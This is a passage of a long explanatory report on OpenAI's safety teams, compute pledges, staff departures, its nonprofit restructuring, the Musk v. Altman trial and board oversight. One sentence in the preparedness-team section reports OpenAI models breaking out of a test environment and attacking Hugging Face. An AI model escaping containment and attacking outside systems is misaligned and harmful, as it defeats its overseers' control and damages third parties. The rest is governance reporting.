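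Yann LeCun of Meta, who didn't believe AGI was near, gave an unflattering explanation for the departures. He wrote that people who convince one another that a great evil is coming grow more and more extreme, until the organisation that pays them pushes them aside and they leave. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* considered the related theory that OpenAI had decided the danger was exaggerated, but found that Schulman's views contradicted it. Schulman thought AGI was possible within two or three years. He also said that if it came much sooner than expected, OpenAI might want to slow training and release until it knew how to handle it safely, so a company that wanted to stop worrying about AGI would have been unlikely to choose him.

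### The missing computing power

Other outlets did the main reporting on the team's collapse. Bloomberg broke the news that OpenAI had dissolved it, and four days later Fortune published an investigation of the 20% pledge. Leike had written that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" (computing power). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to the promised share.

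OpenAI set each team's allowance of chips every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chip time between reviews. According to Kahn's sources, managers routinely refused the superalignment team's requests, although its share was far below 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Murati had complained in 2022 about the company's haste, so the competition for chips may have had as much to do with the company being overstretched as with indifference to safety. The shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team still produced the weak-to-strong paper.

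The wording of the pledge makes it hard to say exactly when OpenAI broke it. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge in May 2024. In the announcement, OpenAI also promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that work elsewhere in the company counted too. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company added data centres.

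None of this explains why managers turned down requests from the team that OpenAI had called its main research bet on the problem. The company did not answer Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares, but their accounts match what Leike wrote under his own name. Together, these accounts make a strong case that the team never got what readers of the announcement would have expected.

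The sources disagreed about what caused the shortage. Five said it got worse after the November crisis. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work and no longer helped direct the team, which left it with nobody influential enough to argue for more chips. Another source said the team had been short from the beginning. If so, the crisis can't fully explain the shortage, because OpenAI was already falling behind on its pledge when Sutskever was at the height of his influence. Either way, the team had in practice already lost one of its two leaders when Heaven's article about its work appeared in December.

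### The exits that followed

More researchers left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April, said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu were among those who had left. Including Sutskever, Leike and Aschenbrenner, at least six of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper were gone. Schulman had also left, about three months after taking over from Leike.

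Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone's reasons, but he suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about its risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. It had set up a safety and security committee in May, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. Kokotajlo's figures are one critic's count, though the list of names partly supports them. They don't show that safety research stopped, since he said that some former members of the superalignment team were doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

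### Chen and Pachocki's answer

For *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI's research*, which the magazine published in July 2025, Heaven interviewed Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Heaven pointed out that most of the superalignment team had left, and asked both men what they thought of the concerns that Leike and others had expressed when they left.

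Chen called the departures personal decisions. He suggested that a researcher may expect the field to develop in a certain way and the company may not change to match. He and Pachocki both said that alignment had become part of OpenAI's core business and no longer belonged to one team. Pachocki argued that a model is no use as a product if it doesn't behave as expected. He thought that the risks people had imagined two years earlier were mostly theoretical, and that many alignment problems had since become practical.

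Pachocki had a point about current models. By 2025 OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make them follow instructions, and researchers could study their real failures instead of guessing. Work on current models also overlaps with work on AGI safety. Goldman noted that some of the most effective ways of controlling existing chatbots came from people who were worried about AGI.

But the superalignment team existed because its founders expected methods that work on today's models to fail on much more capable ones. Customers can complain about a chatbot that ignores their instructions, but commercial pressure does little to correct errors that no human can spot. Chen's reply also fits poorly with Leike's complaint, which was that he could not get the chips for research that OpenAI had publicly called essential, not that the field had moved on.

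Spreading safety work across a company can put it closer to the people who build the models, but nobody may have the job of defending it when chips are scarce. Kahn's sources thought the superalignment team had fared badly once it lost Sutskever's backing, even with the advantages of a name, a leader and a public pledge.

### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI has since broken up another team with alignment in its name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other work and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". Altman had announced the team in September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving.

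OpenAI confirmed the change to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. A spokesperson attributed it to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company and said that the staff were doing similar work in their new positions, but could not say where those were. Ropek described the group as OpenAI's internal alignment research unit. Platformer described its purpose less specifically, as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. If Platformer is right, the group was never a replacement for the superalignment team, and its closure is weak evidence of how much technical research OpenAI was doing.

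The preparedness team had the more concrete job of assessing whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designing ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) repeated the report and added that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

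The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." She added the denial to the top of her article and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, but they disagree about whether those people, who share a boss, are still a team.

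## The nonprofit's restructuring and the Musk v. Altman trial

### The end of the profit cap

In the autumn of 2024, a few months after OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, news emerged that the company planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". That role gave her a say over OpenAI's board, which had seemed unaccountable in 2023.

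According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. Attorney General Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The company completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025.

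MIT Technology Review wrote little about the restructuring plan in 2024 and 2025. Its sustained coverage of the nonprofit came with the trial in spring 2026, about six months after the new structure took effect.

The business is now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

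All of these owners now hold ordinary shares, so their profits are no longer capped. Under the 2019 rules, the nonprofit was entitled to any profits left after investors and staff had reached their caps. That claim would have been worth a great deal if OpenAI had become one of the most profitable companies in history, and perhaps nothing otherwise. The Foundation's stake now gains about $26 billion for every $100 billion rise in the company's value, unless new share issues dilute it. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented this as an advantage because the nonprofit would have major resources "before AGI arrives". But the nonprofit gave up most of its claim to the extreme profits that the founders had thought AGI might bring.

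A warrant, a right to receive more shares later, restores part of that claim. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets additional shares, and the higher the price, the more it gets.

### The conditions

Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments on how OpenAI would run the new structure. The fullest version is a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October. Its main terms, most of which Delaware also obtained, are these:

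- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and cannot change it without the nonprofit's written approval. It needs the same approval to sell itself.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
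- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- OpenAI must warn California at least 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or of mission, and senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

The power to halt releases is stronger than any the superalignment team had, since that team had to ask managers even for chips. Kolter's right to the company's information also addresses a weakness that the old board's dealings with Altman exposed, because he does not have to depend on what the chief executive chooses to tell him. He still needs the company to record the important facts and pass them on.

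In 2019, the capped-profit company's first duty was to the Charter in everything it did. Now directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, but on other questions, such as prices, advertising or whom to sell to, they can weigh it against shareholders' interests. Much therefore depends on which questions count as safety. Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's articles of incorporation do not define the term. Both are campaigners in EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups that has pressed regulators to intervene.

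The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. It could sell the whole stake and still choose the company's directors. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's own board decides whether to relinquish the Class N shares, and doing so would end the nonprofit's control even if it kept the stake.

### Musk's case

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business to enrich themselves. Michelle Kim, a lawyer and reporter, covered the trial for the magazine in weekly reports through April and May 2026. She reported that Musk had donated $38 million to OpenAI and was seeking up to $134 billion from the company and Microsoft. Ruwitch (2026), covering the verdict for the US public broadcaster NPR, put the maximum at $150 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk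 also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to dismantle the for-profit business.

Musk's case depended on what his co-founders had promised him. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that he had sued too late.

Both sides drew evidence from 2017. That year the founders decided they would need a for-profit company to raise enough money, but they could not agree on who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. The others refused, and he left the board in early 2018. His attempt to run a for-profit OpenAI weakened his claim that he had donated on the understanding that there would never be one. It did not defeat his case entirely, because discussing a for-profit company with a donor is not the same as getting his consent to build one without him.

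Brockman's private journal from the same period was better evidence for Musk. Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him. He also worried that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then converted it three months later, their statement would have been a lie. He was writing for himself, with no lawsuit in view, so the entries are hard to dismiss as posturing. They show that he thought Musk was owed some honesty about the plan, but they are weaker evidence of a binding promise. OpenAI's 2019 change was also less drastic than the conversion he had feared, because it left the nonprofit in charge of the new company.

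### The verdict

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May and sent word less than two hours later that they had finished, interrupting a hearing on what Musk should get if he won. They found that he had missed the legal deadline for bringing his claims, so they did not have to decide what the journal proved. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

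The finding is easy to understand because OpenAI publicly announced its capped-profit company in March 2019 and Musk sued about five years later. To get round the filing deadline, he had to convince the jury that he could not have recognised the alleged wrong until much later.

In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) noted that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. They expected an appeal court to consider only a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position would have noticed that OpenAI had changed. OpenAI's defence that it never made the promise at issue also remains untested, because the company won on timing alone.

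Murray and Andhov concluded that private individuals are poorly placed to enforce the rules that bind nonprofits. Musk was an odd person to defend a charity, since he owned a rival AI company that stood to gain if the court broke up OpenAI. The attorneys general have a better claim to represent the public, and Musk's missed deadline does not determine what they can do. The California memorandum sends any dispute over its terms to a state court in San Francisco. According to Bracy and Aguilar, Bonta's office has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, though they did not describe its subject.

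### Horwitz's objection

Kim gave the most space to an argument neither side was making. Jill Horwitz, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told her that OpenAI's nonprofit had no voice, money or staff of its own, and that the public would lose no matter which side won.

The second half of Horwitz's argument is open to question. Had Musk won the full $134 billion, the nonprofit would have received slightly more than its whole stake in the company was worth at the restructuring. The public might have gained less than that figure suggests, because the same judgment could have dismantled the business that gave the stake its value. The court would also have had to find someone to run a very rich charity with hardly any independent staff. If OpenAI won, the existing directors would stay in place. Horwitz's pessimism therefore depends on the first half of her argument, that the nonprofit barely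 exists apart from the company.

OpenAI says the nonprofit is in control and richly funded. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor called the new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". He chairs the nonprofit and is a director of the company, so he was praising a structure that gives him power in both organizations.

The California memorandum slightly supports Horwitz on the question of the nonprofit's voice. The nonprofit is one of the memorandum's two parties, but a deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, the operating company, signed for it. In court, the nonprofit was also a defendant alongside the business and its executives. Musk was asking for money to be paid to the nonprofit, and a charity with its own lawyers might at least have considered whether it wanted that money.

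The overlap between the two boards is more serious. At the time of the trial the nonprofit had eight directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, Kolter, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says it did this "to avoid fragmented governance", and the idea has some merit. McCauley had testified that the old structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the nonprofit's directors informed, and people who attend the company's board meetings learn a lot about the company.

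The nonprofit Foundation and the company have different interests, but they have to agree on how much help the company owes the Foundation, when the Foundation should sell shares, and whether it should ever give up control. Seven of the eight people deciding for the Foundation also had duties to the company. California's remedy was annual training in which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers remind them that their duties are to the mission.

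The conflict should be smaller on safety matters, because both boards must then put the mission first. But every member of the safety committee except Kolter also sat on the company's board. To halt a model's release, he would need the votes of directors who had helped oversee the business that wanted to release it.

### Christiano's appointment

The attorneys general had foreseen some of this. Delaware gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, and Kolter counted as one. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI named Paul Christiano as a director. He had worked at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI in line with human interests, and had later advised the US government on AI standards. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he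 would join both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer at the company. The Foundation is the more reliable source on its own appointment, and by its account he meets Delaware's condition.

California's wording is stricter. It calls for at least one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board within the year. Christiano qualifies if "current" means anyone on the nonprofit's board when the year ended. If it means someone who was a director when OpenAI signed in October 2025, he does not, and one of the other seven would have had to leave the company's board. Adding Christiano gives the nonprofit one more independent director, but moving an existing director would also have reduced the number of people who sit on both boards.

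He also joined the safety committee, so Kolter now has a colleague there who knows the technical problems well and has no vote at the company. This is a real improvement on the board the jury heard about in May, but the two are still heavily outnumbered on the full board, unless several of the seven have since left one of the two boards.

No appointment can settle whether the nonprofit could use its powers against the company's wishes. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who campaigned against the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. This overstates the history, since the directors did try to impose their judgement when they fired Altman in 2023. They lost within five days, and Altman later called the board's inability to enforce the firing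 a governance failure. The new structure leaves the causes of that failure in place. Employees can still threaten to leave, Microsoft still owns more of the company than the nonprofit does, and shareholders can now profit from its growth without a cap.

Bracy and Aguilar take the nonprofit's powers more seriously than Weissman does. In July 2026, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion, they urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the sale or attach conditions to it until the company had fully disclosed the risks, including that a charity legally bound to put its mission above the share price could choose the company's directors. Both campaigns want tighter supervision of OpenAI, so each had reason to stress the reading that suited its audience. The nonprofit does have these legal powers, but Weissman doubts that seven directors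 of the company would use them against it, and nothing since 2023 has tested whether they would.

### The richest charity in America

Horwitz's description is most out of date about money. On 1 December 2026 the New York Times reported on the nonprofit's first tax filing since the restructuring, in an article quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to shares valued at another $26.8 billion. The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, and the Times thought the figure had almost certainly risen since.

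The Foundation could spend very little of this straight away. The $140.2 billion was in shares of one company, not yet publicly traded, and the rest included the warrant, which yields nothing unless the share price passes its milestone. Because the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's valuation, its safety decisions can affect its charitable budget. If the safety committee halted an important model, the company's value could fall, and each drop of $100 billion would cost the Foundation about $26 billion that it might have spent on medical research. The safety rule requires the directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests, but they still have a charitable reason to care about the share price, since it affects the size of the largest charitable fund in the country.

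The nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, although it had held its new wealth for only the last two months of that year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, adds that by early December 2026 the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The $1 billion is a large sum for a new grant-maker, but only about 0.6% of the nonprofit's assets. American law requires most private foundations to spend roughly 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not classed as a private foundation. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for protecting society against the risks of AI, but gave no date in the announcement.

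The nonprofit has also hired more staff in 2026, so Horwitz's third complaint is becoming less true. The California memorandum obliges the company to supply reasonable services that the nonprofit lacks, including the company's own employees and AI models, for free. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This help is generous for the nonprofit's work of making grants, but less suitable for its work of supervising the company that lends it the staff.
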